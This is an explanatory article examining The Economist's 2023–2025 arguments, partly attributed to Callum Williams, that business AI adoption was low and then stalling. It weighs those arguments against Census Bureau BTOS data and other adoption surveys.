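# Callum Williams on how many businesses use AI: the survey evidence, 2023 to 2025

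## Callum Williams and the Census Bureau's survey of businesses

Callum Williams is senior economics writer at The Economist. He has worked there since 2014, writing about the world economy, especially jobs, housing and political economy, according to *Callum Williams*, his author page at his publisher, Hachette Book Group. His book *The Classical School* (2020) is about the history of economic thought. The Improve the News Foundation's profile, also titled *Callum Williams*, lists artificial intelligence and the future of employment among his subjects.

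Between 2023 and 2025 The Economist argued, in economics coverage to which Williams contributed, that few firms used AI and, by November 2025, that its use had stopped growing. The articles drew on official and private surveys, especially the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of American businesses. Much of the disagreement about the articles stems from what that survey counts.

### Which articles are Williams's

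The Economist seldom prints bylines, so attributing articles to Williams takes some care. According to its website, the custom arose because James Wilson, the founding editor, wrote almost all of the first few issues, and leaving off his name made one man look like a staff. Today anonymity lets many writers speak with one voice. Journalists often work on articles together, editors rework some of them heavily, and the paper credits the result to its "hive mind". However, special reports carry their author's name, retiring editors sign a farewell editorial, and the paper identifies its journalists in audio and video. Kluth (2008), who was then on the paper's staff, notes in *Why The Economist has no bylines* that its annual magazine, then called The World In and now The World Ahead, also prints names.

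Only one article on AI adoption is credited to Williams by someone in a position to know, his colleague Arjun Ramani. The Economist's *Your employer is (probably) unprepared for artificial intelligence* (2023) appeared without a byline on 16 July 2023. In Money Talks, the paper's economics newsletter, Ramani then set out an argument that "my colleague, Callum Williams, and I write this week". The Reductionist, a blogger, copied the passage into a post called *AI Vey (Shared as a Public Service.)*. The copied passage does not include the article's title, but it closely matches the article. Both contrast the speed of consumers with the "full-scale reorganisation" that businesses would need, and both cite a survey in which around 40% of small American firms were staying away from AI. The website beSpacific reproduced another Economist text whose writer credits the same argument to "my colleagues",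 which is consistent with a joint article but is weak evidence by itself.

It is not established who wrote the other articles, including the one from November 2025, which the Australian site The Nightly reprinted as The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom even as business adoption but workplace usage*. No World Ahead article, podcast or post by Williams on AI adoption has been found. Given the subjects he covers, he may well have contributed to several of the articles, but only the July 2023 one can safely be attributed to him, and he shares the credit for it with Ramani and their editors.

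### Why the number of firms matters

In that article Ramani and Williams wrote that AI's economic impact "will be muted unless millions of firms" outside technology centres such as Silicon Valley adopt it. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the spread of a technology from the firms that first use it to the rest of the economy. Part of the reason diffusion matters is arithmetic. If firms with a twentieth of a country's output use AI to produce 20% more, and the others carry on as before, national output rises by only 1%. The Economist's *The widespread adoption of AI by companies will take a while* uses the 2010s as a cautionary example. In that decade innovative firms took up new technology, many others did not bother, and productivity growth in the rich world averaged about 1% a year.

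The second argument concerns who will pay for the data centres. The Economist's *Whether office workers will actually use artificial intelligence is the next challenge* says that "AI needs trillions in revenue to justify the boom", and argues that the cloud companies and AI laboratories need customers well beyond software engineering. This argument is looser than the first, because revenue depends on how much customers spend as well as how many there are. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note, allows that very heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could be enough to justify the investment. If so, the builders could do well while most firms ignored AI, and the wider productivity gain would still not arrive.

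### How the survey works

The Census Bureau added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) in September 2023, two months after the article that Williams is known to have co-written. The survey was therefore evidence only for the articles that followed.

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024), the bureau's own paper on the AI questions, describes the survey's design. Once a year the bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million private businesses with employees from its national register. The sample excludes government and self-employed people with no staff. The bureau splits it into six groups of about 200,000 and surveys one group every two weeks. After 12 weeks it starts again with the first group, so a firm gets the questions four or five times a year.

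Most firms do not reply. The response rate averaged about 16% in the first months of the AI questions. By the end of 2025, on Allen's figures, each survey brought in about 20,000 replies, or one for every ten firms approached. The bureau weights the replies to adjust for the firms that stay silent, and the results are meant to represent employers nationally and by state, sector and size. Two features of the design affect how much weight the numbers can bear:

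- Consecutive surveys go to different firms. A small rise or fall from one fortnight to the next may only mean that a different group answered, which is one reason Allen averages four surveys at a time.
- The bureau does not sample large firms more heavily, as it does in many of its other surveys. Firms with 250 or more employees made up 2.2% of replies in late 2025. That is roughly 440 firms per survey, standing in for more than half of the workforce.

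In its main AI question, the bureau named a two-week period and asked, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" It listed machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. It also asked whether the business expected to use AI in this way during the next six months. In autumn 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase "in producing goods or services" with broader wording.

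The companion question has had some success as a forecast. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. Allen found that the adoption rate (the share of firms the survey counts as using AI) was in line with that by the end of June.

The short recall period also means that the survey measures current use, so it will give a lower figure than a survey that asks whether a firm has ever adopted AI. A firm that uses an AI tool once a quarter, for example to prepare its accounts, will truthfully answer no in most fortnights.

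Respondents can also answer "do not know", and the bureau keeps those answers in the total when it calculates the adoption rate. In February 2024 the rate was 5.4% with those answers included and 6.0% without them. Bonney and colleagues found that firms unsure about their current use were larger, with 49 employees on average, against 34 for firms that used AI and 19 for firms that did not. In a big company, the person who fills in the form may work in accounts and not know whether the engineers use AI.

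### Why the bureau chose a strict question

The bureau deliberately chose conservative wording. It asked about the production of goods or services to capture AI use that mattered to the business and exclude minor use, such as an employee once having a chatbot edit an email. Bonney and colleagues accept that firms may not report incidental use and may not even know about AI built into software they buy. They argue that the survey captures "more direct and significant use of AI", which is what anyone looking for economic effects should track.

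That seems a reasonable choice for 2023. When the bureau tested the questions on businesses before launch, their most common difficulty was deciding what counts as AI, so it added a link to a definition. A looser question would have left even more to each respondent's judgement.

Respondents may not have separated production from other uses as the bureau intended. From December 2023 to February 2024 the bureau ran a supplement that asked which kinds of AI firms used, again "in producing goods or services". Marketing automation was among the most common answers, along with virtual agents and the analysis of data and text. Marketing is not strictly production, so some firms evidently read the phrase as "in running the business". Others presumably took it literally and answered no even though they used the same tools. The production wording therefore probably undercounted business use as a whole,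 and it did not reliably measure use in production either.

A "yes" also doesn't show how extensively a firm uses AI. A firm that used it for one small step in making its product counts the same as a firm that has rebuilt itself around it. Ramani and Williams's standard was reorganisation, "far more than using the occasional chatbot". A high BTOS rate would therefore not refute their argument, though a low rate supports it, since firms that do not use AI at all cannot have reorganised around it.

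### Counting firms and counting workers

The Census Bureau's headline adoption rate is firm-weighted, which means every firm counts equally and a bakery with three staff has as much influence as Walmart. An employment-weighted rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its number of employees, can be quite different even when it is calculated from the same answers.

The choice matters because most American firms are tiny, but most Americans work for larger ones. John Haltiwanger, an economist at the University of Maryland who advises the Census Bureau's AI group, says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that 90% of US firms have fewer than 20 employees and that these firms account for about 20% of employment. The median firm has fewer than five employees.

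The table below gives a worked example. The shares of firms and workers come from Allen, and the adoption rates are the BTOS figures for October 2026, under the broader wording. The firm-weighted rate is the sum of each group's adoption rate multiplied by its share of firms. The employment-weighted rate uses each group's share of workers instead.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Adoption rate | Points added, firm-weighted | Points added, employment-weighted |
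|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 23% | 21.9 | 6.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All firms | 100% | 100% | | about 23% | about 34% |

The last two columns use the same survey answers but weight them differently. Firms with 250 or more employees add less than half a percentage point to the firm-weighted rate, because there are so few of them, but almost 23 points to the employment-weighted rate.

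If anything, 34% is a little low, because the calculation treats all firms within a size group alike. In the early BTOS data, about 7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, but those that did employed about 9% of the group's workers, so AI use was more common among the larger firms in the group.

Confusion between the two rates has made the public argument harder to follow. Haltiwanger gives the example of an Atlanta Federal Reserve survey whose adoption rate of close to 80% drew much attention. That rate was weighted by employment, so comparing it directly with the Census Bureau's headline figure exaggerates the disagreement between the surveys.

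The firm-weighted rate is the natural measure for Ramani and Williams's article, because they wrote about millions of ordinary firms. The employment-weighted rate is probably a better guide to the effect on national output, since a change at a company with 50,000 staff affects output more than a change at a corner shop.

But an employment-weighted rate of 34% means that 34% of workers are at firms that report some use of AI, not that 34% of workers use it. If the billing office of a hospital group with 10,000 staff uses AI and nobody else there does, all 10,000 count towards the figure. At most, the rate is what Bonney and colleagues call "a rough measure of worker exposure to AI".

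It is therefore surprising that the employment-weighted rate is lower than the share of workers who use AI themselves. Allen reports that the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, found that about 41% of the workforce used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code on request) for their jobs in November 2025. The employment-weighted rate in the BTOS was 34% almost a year later. The two surveys cover slightly different groups of people, and some large employers in the BTOS answer "do not know", which lowers its rate. Even so, the most likely explanation is that many workers use AI at firms that report not using it.

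## The articles of 2023 and 2024: why adoption was judged low

When Ramani and Williams wrote their article in July 2023, ChatGPT was less than eight months old and the Census Bureau had not yet asked about AI in the BTOS. They had very little data on what firms were doing with the new tools, so they argued mainly from history: businesses had been slow to adopt earlier technologies and had become even slower since the mid-2000s.

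### The argument from earlier technologies

Ramani and Williams opened their piece in The Economist with the tractor. In 1920 only 4% of American farms had one, and by the 1950s fewer than half did. They then cited the latest official estimate for AI, which was that 1.6% of American firms used machine learning in 2020.

That figure is a poor measure of AI use. It probably comes from the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, which covered ten technologies. Machine learning was only one of several related to AI, according to *Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses* (Dinlersoz, 2024). In an earlier round, covering 2017, a little under 6% of firms used at least one of the AI-related technologies, according to Brookings' *How are Americans using AI*. That broader count includes too much. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) points out that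 early voice recognition often relied on methods that would not count as AI today. Both figures also predate ChatGPT, so they give a starting point for adoption but don't measure how firms were responding to it.

Ramani and Williams used Japan and France to argue that spreading a technology matters as much as inventing it. Japan produces more patents per person than any country except South Korea. Yet in the late 2010s only 47% of its large firms used computers to manage supply chains, compared with 95% in New Zealand. The Economist estimated that Japan is about 40% poorer than would be expected from its innovation. France is average at innovation but very good at spreading new methods. The productivity gap between a top French firm and a middling one is less than half the gap in Britain.

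They argued that since the mid-2000s the rest of the world has come to resemble Japan. Consumers take up new apps faster than ever, but a fifth of firms in rich countries have no website. The firms that adopt technology have moved further ahead of the rest in productivity. At Britain's most productive firms, output per worker rose from £98,000 in 2010 to £108,500 in 2019, after inflation, while at the least productive firms it did not rise.

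They offered three explanations:

- **The nature of new technology.** Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, holds that electricity and the other great inventions of the 19th and 20th centuries raised productivity far more than anything since. Firms have less reason to hurry after a minor improvement. Machine learning may also demand more skilled workers and better managers.
- **Weak competition.** In the early 21st century fewer new firms started up and workers changed jobs less often. Workers carry new methods from one employer to the next, so diffusion slowed.
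- **Regulation.** Heavily regulated industries, including health care, education and construction, make up a quarter of American GDP, and firms in them face less pressure to become efficient.

*Not so fast*, The Economist's editorial of 1 July 2023, used the 2010s as a cautionary example and blamed managers and trade unions for resisting change.

Ramani and Williams allowed that AI might spread faster than other recent technologies. Almost any firm can think of a use for it. New firms were forming at the fastest pace in a decade, and workers were changing jobs more often. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that weak firms might have the strongest incentive to adopt AI, because they had the most to gain. AI was also being added to software that firms already had, such as Microsoft Word and Google Docs, so a firm could get it without deciding to adopt it.

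These concessions weaken two of the three explanations. If competition was reviving, its earlier weakness was a poor guide to the future. Gordon's point about minor inventions hardly applies to a technology that Ramani and Williams called "undoubtedly revolutionary". That leaves regulation and the difficulty of using AI well, and Ramani and Williams emphasise the difficulty most. The largest gains would come when firms reorganised around AI, for example by adapting models to their own data, but bosses worried about privacy did not want to send that data elsewhere.

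They also thought that AI was expensive. A complex query to the latest version of ChatGPT could cost $1–2, so 20 in an hour would cost more than the median American earns in that time. But on those numbers, a query pays for itself if it saves more than a few minutes of work. They accepted that costs would fall but thought it could take years.

The articles cited only one survey on attitudes to the new tools, by GoDaddy, a web-hosting company. It found that around 40% of small American businesses were uninterested in AI. The majority were therefore interested or undecided, only months after most could have first heard of ChatGPT.

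### Official and private surveys in 2024

A year later The Economist had data on AI use. *What happened to the artificial-intelligence revolution?*, published in the issue of 6 July 2024 under the headline *A sequence of zeroes*, contrasted the low adoption rates from official statisticians with the much higher ones from private companies.

| Survey | Who was counted | What counted as use | Rate |
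|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau (BTOS) | Firms with employees | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | 5% |
| Statistics Canada | Firms with employees | AI in producing goods or delivering services, past 12 months | 6% |
| British surveys | Businesses | AI use as of March 2024, under a different question | 20% |
| McKinsey | People answering for their company | Company "regularly using" generative AI | Nearly two-thirds |
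| Microsoft and LinkedIn | Office workers worldwide | Own use of generative AI | 75% |

The Economist preferred the official figures because statistics agencies survey all kinds of firms, across a wider range of industries than Microsoft and LinkedIn do. It called the Census Bureau's estimates the best available.

That is a good reason not to apply the 75% to the whole economy, but the figure may still be right, since an office worker can use ChatGPT every day at a firm that reports no AI in production. Likewise, McKinsey's respondents could say yes if any part of a large company used AI regularly. In *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, a Federal Reserve review, Crane, Green and Soto (2025) found firm surveys with rates from 5% to about 40% and attributed part of the spread to differences in measurement. The Economist had chosen a figure from the bottom of that range that was probably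 too low for business use in general.

The three official rates are not directly comparable either. The Canadian 6% comes from Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2024), which drew on 10,173 replies from April and May 2024. Its question is worded much like the American one but covers a year instead of a fortnight. A longer period should include more firms that used AI, yet the Canadian rate was only one percentage point higher than the American. This suggests that a smaller share of firms in Canada than in America were using AI in any given fortnight.

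Britain's 20% is harder to compare with the American figure. The Economist warned that the questions differed, and wording alone can produce a gap of that size. In the European Union's survey of firms, the share using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). So British firms may not have been ahead of American ones. The change in the British share over time is more useful evidence. The share had also been 20% the previous September, which suggests slow growth, though over only six months.

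### Why firms held back

The Economist explained the slow uptake mostly by looking at firms that had tried AI or seriously considered it. These firms worried about data security, biased algorithms and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). McDonald's had dropped a trial of AI at its drive-throughs after errors such as adding $222-worth of chicken nuggets to one order. A consultant complained of "pilotitis", meaning so many small trials that a company cannot tell where to invest. Other firms were waiting because anything they bought might soon be out of date.

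In *Companies using AI have nearly doubled*, an Associated Press report on the bureau's paper (Schneider, 2024), Census researchers said that many small businesses, such as barber shops and dry cleaners, did not yet see a use for AI. Two-thirds of the firms not using AI expected to remain non-users. Not seeing a use is a simpler reason than data security or pilotitis, and it probably covers more firms, because those are problems for companies with a technology budget and most American firms have only a handful of staff.

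The Economist found that firms past the experimental stage were using AI for a narrow range of tasks, mainly customer service and marketing. Starbucks, for instance, used it to make more personalised offers. Because the survey asked about AI use in production, the 5% may leave out some of these uses, and the omission could be large. According to the St. Louis Fed, 35% of EU firms that use AI use it in marketing and sales, and only about 21% use it in production.

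### Share prices, jobs and investment

The Economist also looked for signs of AI outside the surveys. Goldman Sachs had built a share index of companies it thought could increase their earnings most by adopting AI, including Walmart and the tax preparer H&R Block. The index had not beaten the wider stockmarket since the end of 2022, and The Economist concluded that "investors see no prospect of extra profits".

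That conclusion is too strong. The wider market was a hard benchmark to beat because it included the five big technology companies, which by The Economist's own count had gained more than $2 trillion in value over the previous year. Investors may also have expected AI to raise productivity but competition to force companies to pass the gains on to customers.

Unemployment across the rich world was below 5%, wages were growing strongly, and white-collar jobs made up a slightly larger share of American employment than before the pandemic. Klarna, an online lender, said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, but its headcount had started to fall long before. This is good evidence against the predictions of mass lay-offs circulating at the time, but weak evidence of low adoption, because firms that adopt AI rarely cut jobs. In the Canadian survey, 84.9% of the businesses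 using AI reported no change in headcount.

The productivity figures are more relevant. Danish workers surveyed by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard estimated that ChatGPT could halve the time they spent on about a third of their tasks. Yet real output per employee in the median rich country was not growing, and American output per hour was below its pre-2020 trend. Capital spending by S&P 500 companies outside big tech was likely to fall in real terms in 2024. Weak investment fits the view that few firms were reorganising around AI, which would take new equipment and software. It does not rule out widespread light use, since a firm can subscribe to a chatbot for $20 a month per person without any capital spending.

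The Economist noted that most technologies take a while to spread, and it did not claim that adoption would stay low. It calculated that investors expected almost all of big tech's AI earnings to come after 2032.

### The dip of August 2024

The next article, *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (The Economist, August 2024), reported that the BTOS adoption rate had fallen to 4.8% from a peak of 5.4% a few months before.

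The decline mattered because the article was about the "hype cycle", the idea, popularised by the research firm Gartner, that a technology passes from euphoria through disappointment to widespread use. Technologists were citing it as a reason not to worry about AI's bad few weeks on the stockmarket. The Economist went through Gartner's past rankings and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the full cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into disappointment never recover. If firms were already giving up AI, it might be one of the technologies that never recover.

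But the evidence of a decline was weak. Another version of *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, apparently a later one, gives 5.1% instead of 4.8%, which reduces the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 of a percentage point. Consecutive surveys go to different firms, so chance alone could produce a difference of 0.3 points. A fall of 0.6 points would be harder to dismiss, but The Economist was measuring from the highest reading to date, and the highest of many noisy readings is usually a little above the true figure.

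The Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) found growth over the whole year. For each size of firm, Census researchers fitted a straight line to 26 fortnightly estimates from September 2023 to August 2024, and every line sloped upwards. The fitted rate rose from 5.2% to 7.8% among firms with 250 or more employees, and from 4.6% to 5.8% among those with one to four. However, a straight line would not show a pause, and most of the growth may have come in the first six months.

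A pause in adoption seems likely. Bonney and colleagues reported that firms' answers early in 2024 implied 6.6% would be using AI by early autumn. Allen's growth figures imply that the actual rate that September was about 5.7%. Some firms had probably given up AI, since around 14% of users had told the bureau they did not expect to continue using it. The Economist therefore had reason to say that adoption was slow in mid-2024, but not that it was falling.

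Growth then picked up. By September 2025 the rate was 9.9%, according to Santander's *The macroeconomic effects of artificial intelligence*, roughly double the figure in either version of the article. The Census Bureau had not yet changed its question, so new wording cannot explain the increase, though some respondents may have become better at recognising AI in their software. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two connected lines to the data and found growth of 1.2 percentage points a year before about 25 August 2024 and 4.4 points a year afterwards. Poleg chose the date that best fitted the data and calls the result exploratory, but the date falls in the same month that The Economist reported a decline. Canada's rate also doubled, to 12.2% by the second quarter of 2025, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Canadian business use of AI doubled over last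 year*.

### The forecast for 2025

In The World Ahead 2025, its annual collection of forecasts, The Economist still expected AI to spread slowly. *There will be no immediate productivity boost from AI* (2024) put AI use at 5–6% of American businesses, with only 7% planning to use it in the coming months, and noted that electricity and tractors had taken decades to spread.

The adoption forecast was too low, as the rate passed 7% and kept rising. But nine firms in ten still reported no use in the autumn of 2025, and Conversable Economist's *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (2025) fairly described the trend as "not skyrocketing". The main prediction, about productivity, held up better. The Economist's 2026 follow-up, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, accepted that adoption was "starting to rise" but found little gain in productivity so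 far. One reason it gave was that only about 13% of working-age adults used generative AI every day.

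## The article of November 2025: why adoption was judged to be stalling

During 2025 The Economist went from asking why AI was spreading so slowly to arguing that it had stopped spreading. "Why is AI so slow to spread? Economics can explain" appeared in the issue of 19 July. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a technology and business blogger, quotes its main claims. Executives at 44% of S&P 500 companies had discussed AI on earnings calls in the first quarter, and a large bank boasted of "450 use cases", yet AI was "changing business much more slowly than expected". The article compared AI to hundred-dollar bills lying in the street and used economics to explain why firms were not picking them up.

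AI's slow spread was a puzzle only if the typical firm stood to gain much from using it. By November 2025 The Economist was taking more seriously the possibility that AI was not yet worth much to such a firm.

In September, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, charted the BTOS adoption rate for firms with more than 250 employees, averaging six surveys at a time. His chart, in Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, showed that the rate had started to fall. Fortune (2025) put the fall at two percentage points, from a peak of 14% earlier in the year to 12% in late summer. Adoption fell less at firms with 50 to 249 employees, according to Tech.co's *US Census Bureau*. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* called the drop at large firms small and perhaps temporary.

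### The case for a stall

The Economist made its full case that adoption was stalling on 26 November 2025, in "Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening", which The Nightly reprinted. It estimated from the latest BTOS data that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%. It also said adoption had "fallen sharply" at businesses with over 250 staff.

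Big technology firms were going to spend $5 trillion by 2030 on infrastructure to supply AI. JPMorgan Chase estimated that, to make this worthwhile, they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue, up from about $50 billion. The Economist expected consumers to provide only a fraction of that revenue, so businesses would have to provide the rest.

The article considered several reasons for the stall. Trade wars, falling immigration and uncertainty about interest rates might have led firms to postpone investment. This could explain why a company would delay a large project, but it is a poor reason to cancel a cheap subscription. It also fits badly with the BTOS, in which the smallest firms were still increasing their use of AI, although they had no obvious protection from these pressures.

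Office politics was another possible explanation. Nearly two-thirds of executives at S&P 500 companies had mentioned AI in recent earnings calls, but the people who had to put it into practice might have been less keen, perhaps because they feared for their jobs. The Economist cited a survey by Dayforce, a software firm, in which 87% of executives used AI at work, compared with 57% of managers and 27% of employees. The newspaper suggested that middle managers might set up AI projects to please their bosses and then quietly wind them down.

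The Dayforce figures show who uses AI, not whether anyone is winding down a project. Managers, who were supposedly resisting AI, used it at twice the rate of the people below them. The survey is better evidence of a gap between what executives see around them and what most of their staff do.

The last explanation was that firms had tried AI and been disappointed. Here The Economist had more to go on:

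- Deloitte, a consultancy, and a research centre at Hong Kong University polled executives about their AI initiatives. Returns were below expectations for 45% of them and above expectations for only 10%.
- McKinsey argued that in most organisations AI had not yet significantly affected profits across the whole enterprise.
- Yvonne Chen of ShanghaiTech University and colleagues described a "mediocrity trap". Generative AI lets people produce something good enough with little effort. This helps weaker workers, but some of the better ones respond by working less hard, and their productivity falls.

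The Economist also noted that Goldman Sachs's index of likely AI beneficiaries had begun to trail the stockmarket.

The Deloitte poll is the most relevant of these, but it measures returns against expectations, which were high, so a project can disappoint and still be worth keeping. Early disappointment also fits the "productivity J-curve", an idea of the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson that The Economist mentions. It holds that reorganising systems and workflows lowers efficiency for a while before raising it. The mediocrity trap explains weak productivity but not falling use, since workers who use AI to do less work have good reason to keep using it.

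### Four measures of the stall

All these explanations hold only if adoption really had stalled. The Economist relied on three series besides the BTOS. One was a survey of workers that Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues describe in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). The others were the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) and the Ramp AI Index, a monthly estimate of the share of American firms paying for AI, which the fintech firm Ramp calculates from its customers' spending.

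| Series | What it counts | Change The Economist reported | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS, employment-weighted | Workers at firms using AI in production | Down one point, to 11% | "Recently" |
| Hartley and colleagues | Workers using generative AI for their job | From 46% to 37% | June to September 2025 |
| RPS | Adults using generative AI at work every day | From 12.1% to 12.6% | August 2024 to August 2025 |
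| Ramp AI Index | Firms paying for AI | A rise to 40%, then level | Early 2025 onwards |

### The fall at large firms

Because the BTOS reaches so few large firms, the decline might be due to chance. If a share *p* of *n* surveyed firms use AI, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With about 440 large firms answering each survey and 12% of them using AI, the margin is 3 percentage points either way, so a single survey is almost useless for detecting a two-point change. Averaging six surveys, as Slok did, raises the number of replies to about 2,640 and cuts the margin to 1.2 points.

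The difference between two such averages includes the error in both, so its margin of error is wider, about 1.8 points. The fall from 14% to 12% is only just larger than that.

This calculation wrongly treats the replies as a simple random sample. Weighting usually adds noise, and more replies would not correct for differences between the firms that answered and those that did not. Measuring from the peak also tends to exaggerate the fall, as it did in August 2024. On the other hand, the bureau returns to the same firms every 12 weeks, so successive averages share many respondents, and changes between them should be less noisy than the formula implies. On balance, AI use at large firms had probably stopped rising and may have dipped, but data from 440 firms cannot support the claim that it had "fallen sharply".

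The one-point fall in the employment-weighted rate, The Economist's headline estimate, largely repeats the evidence in the Apollo chart. Firms with 250 or more employees account for 56% of workers, so a two-point fall among them lowers the employment-weighted rate by 1.1 points even if nothing changes at smaller firms.

Over the full year to September 2025, however, Allen calculates that the firm-weighted rate rose by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points. Growth did slow in the second quarter, including in most of the five big industries Allen examines. Finance was the exception, with growth of 127% over the year and no slowdown by the end. Even after the dip, the rate for large firms was about 50% higher than the Census Bureau's fitted rate of 7.8% for them in August 2024.

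The Economist had also changed its measure. In 2024 it quoted the firm-weighted rate, but in November 2025 it quoted the employment-weighted rate, which was falling while the firm-weighted rate was still edging up. The choice is defensible, but the article did not tell readers that the rate quoted in earlier articles had doubled.

Whether the dip would have lasted is unknowable, because the bureau replaced the question that same month.

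### The workers who seemed to stop

Hartley's figures showed a much larger fall, from 46% of workers in June to 37% in September. Taken literally, they mean that a fifth of the Americans using generative AI at work stopped within about three months. Sampling error cannot explain the fall, because each of the survey's six waves had about 4,200 respondents, which gives a margin of around two points for a change between waves.

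Other surveys of workers, however, showed that use was rising. Gallup found that the share using AI at work rose from 40% to 45% between the second and third quarters of 2025, and that daily use rose from 8% to 10%. The RPS also recorded an increase. Hartley and colleagues copied their main question from the RPS, "Do you use generative AI for your job?", so wording does not explain the difference either. A change in who responded seems a more likely explanation.

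Their 2026 paper supports the same conclusion. It covers survey waves up to March 2026 and reweights the results to match the education, age and race of the workforce. On this basis, adoption rose sharply in early 2025 and then stayed in the mid-to-high 30s, in percentage terms, for the rest of the year. A reading of 46% in June is hard to reconcile with this, and without the June peak most of the collapse disappears.

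Hartley and colleagues still mention a decline in late 2025, however, and note that Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" were also falling. Searches are weak evidence, since a regular user has little need to look up the name. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, lists the Hartley survey as the only one showing a decrease, while adoption in the Gallup and RPS surveys continues to climb towards 50%. The Hartley survey supports The Economist's claim that adoption had levelled off, but more surveys contradict that claim than support it.

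### A high starting point

The Economist used the RPS figures for daily use at work, which rose by only half a percentage point between August 2024 and August 2025. This result depends heavily on the starting month, because the August 2024 reading, the first in the series, was unusually high. The table shows the daily figures beside the share of workers who use generative AI for their job at all, as published in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

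| Survey | Any use for work | Daily use at work |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3% | 12.1% |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | 9.1% |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | 12.6% |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | 12.0% |

The Economist reports the daily-use figures for August. Allen reports those for November, when daily use stood at 12%, up 2.9 points over the year. If both drew on the same series, daily use grew by about a third between the two Novembers but hardly at all between the two Augusts. Use of any frequency rose by 9.7 points from November to November, and the final quarter had the fastest growth since the survey began.

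The Economist almost certainly did not have the November 2025 results when it went to press, but it could have seen the drop after August 2024. The survey's authors, Bick, Blandin and Deming, had just reported, however, that use was still growing. In *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, published on 13 November, they found that the share of adults using generative AI, counting use at home as well as at work, had risen by 10 percentage points in a year, to 54.6%.

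It was reasonable for The Economist to look at daily use, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a month will do little for productivity or for anyone's revenue. Daily use slipped slightly between August and November 2025 while overall use jumped, which suggests that many of the new users were occasional ones.

The RPS has a weakness too, because its respondents come from an online panel that people choose to join. Bick, Blandin and colleagues acknowledge in *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (2025) that such people may differ from everyone else in ways that weighting cannot fix. People who fill in online surveys for a couple of dollars may well be keener on software than average, which would inflate the estimated level of AI use more than the trend, unless the panel's members changed over time.

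Use of generative AI at work kept growing in 2026 and reached 45% in May, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The paper still calls adoption "shallow" because fewer than 3% of job tasks have an adoption rate above 50%. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of all working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% around the second quarter of 2026.

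Using Gallup's panel of more than 30,000 employees, Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, found instead that growth in AI use after 2024 came from occasional users becoming frequent ones, not from new adopters. If so, The Economist was partly right that AI had stopped gaining new users, but wrong to call demand for it "surprisingly flimsy", because existing users were relying on it more.

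### The plateau in spending

The Economist's best evidence of a pause was the Ramp AI Index, which records payments and so does not depend on how people interpret a survey question. Adoption rose steeply to 40% of firms in early 2025 and then levelled off. LPL Research's *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here* reports that adoption among small and medium-sized firms had fallen by September.

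The pause did not last, as that title predicted. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* puts the rate at 46.6% in December 2025, after the largest monthly rise since April. That implies 45% in November, so growth had already resumed when the article appeared, although the figures showing this had not yet been published. By September 2026 more than half of the businesses in the index were paying for AI, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

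The index misses free tools and AI features inside other software. If a firm cancels its chatbot subscription because its office software now includes a chatbot, the index would record it as having given up AI. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American firms, so the index shows whether adoption is rising or falling more reliably than it shows the share of firms using AI.

### What the critics said and what the article conceded

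The most detailed criticism came from *A Questionable A.I. Plateau*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy. It objects that The Economist's metrics are "all over the place" and mostly come from surveys, even though people may not know that the software they use contains generative AI. It also points out that the fall in the Census data was The Economist's own estimate, not one the bureau had published.

Four different measures that all turned down together would be more convincing than one. These four did not, and The Economist compared them over different periods: a few months for one, a single quarter for another and a full year for a third. A different starting month would have shown clear growth in the RPS.

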